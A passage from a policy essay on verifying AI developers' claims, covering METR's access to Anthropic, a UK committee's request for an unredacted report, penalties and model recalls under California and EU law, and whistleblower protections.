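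The public could not have learned this from the August report alone. A carbon auditor who publicly criticised a client would probably lose their business, but Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, five months after METR's critical review of the February report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

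*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's two critical reviews suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But the reviews don't resolve the concern about authority, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay, whereas a bank supervisor can stay in a bank that wants it to leave.

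On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and might help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that confidentiality was a reason not to publish the evidence, but did not prevent the company from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

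Byrne's distinction seems right. Anthropic may have good reason to keep its training methods from competitors, and publishing them could speed up the progress that worries METR. But these are weaker reasons to withhold the methods from a public body that can keep secrets. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's reasoning without publishing anything. Disclosure to a public body and a second evaluation would both be easier to arrange if a law gave officials or evaluators a right to the evidence, as the EU has done for its AI Office.

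### Fines, recalls and deleted models

A law against false reporting also needs a penalty large enough to matter. Suppose a developer would gain by understating its training compute, and that a regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding out. A company that cared only about money would be deterred only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

California's law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a violation has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which a leading developer might recover by releasing a model a few hours earlier. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, and the expected fine at the same chance of detection would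 be at most €60 million. Better detection would raise the expected penalty under both laws, but in California it could not exceed $1 million per violation. Damage to the company's reputation could cost it more.

A fine doesn't undo the effects of a false claim. A registry can nearly undo them for a carbon credit, because another project can in principle remove or avoid the same amount of carbon. If the European Commission discovered that a developer had under-reported a model's compute, it could add the model to its systemic-risk list, and the developer would then have to carry out the evaluations it had avoided. But customers would already have used the model for months, and the evaluations couldn't undo any harm from that use.

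The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is straightforward when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch off access. It is much harder once the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, because people can copy them within hours and a regulator has no means of finding every copy.

American regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition software developed with customers' photos without proper consent. A regulator could order the deletion of a large language model trained in breach of a limit. This would deprive the developer of an expensive product, but its researchers would still know what they had learned, and other models trained on the deleted model's answers would still exist.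 To confirm the deletion, an inspector would have to rule out hidden copies, which is harder than confirming that a registry has cancelled a serial number.

Because recall is so uncertain, AI developers should put money at risk before training begins. A regulator could take a deposit, much as Pande and colleagues propose taking collateral from a carbon project, and return it once a verifier had confirmed the developer's account. A deposit would be most useful with small developers, which might go bankrupt before paying a fine. For the largest companies, it would have to be enormous to influence a decision about a training run.

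### Whistleblowers

Some people inside a company usually know that a claim is false before any auditor does. An engineer who worked on an undeclared training run knows about it without power-meter readings. Employees can also reveal things that instruments can't measure, such as a manager telling testers to stop before they found anything alarming.

Suppose k people know about a false claim and each has an independent probability p of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for catching a false training step. If 100 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 63 percent. If only ten people know, it is 10 percent. A company can reduce these odds by telling fewer people. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because one threat of dismissal may discourage everyone who knows. As AI systems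 do more of the work of training their successors, fewer employees may know enough to report anything.

Employees also have financial reasons to stay silent. Many own shares or options in the company, which would lose value after a scandal. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned this practice after journalists exposed it in May 2024. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

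Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI developers has since improved. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids developers to retaliate against them for reporting serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A technician who only maintains the chips may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. In Europe, the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

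Financial regulators go further and pay for information. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2023 it publicly asked for tips about fraud in carbon markets. A similar reward for reporting a false compute claim would be small in California, where the penalty for a violation might be $1 million. An employee with valuable shares would lose far more by reporting than the reward would provide.

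A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so an inspector still has to check it, but it can make the inspection much less work. Instead of sampling a year of chip records at random, the inspector could examine the two weeks an employee named. If outsiders had saved the roots of the developer's training log, they could also test an allegation that someone had rewritten it. An employee who alleged that a run was never logged would have to give the inspector something else to look for, such as the building, the dates or the number of chips.
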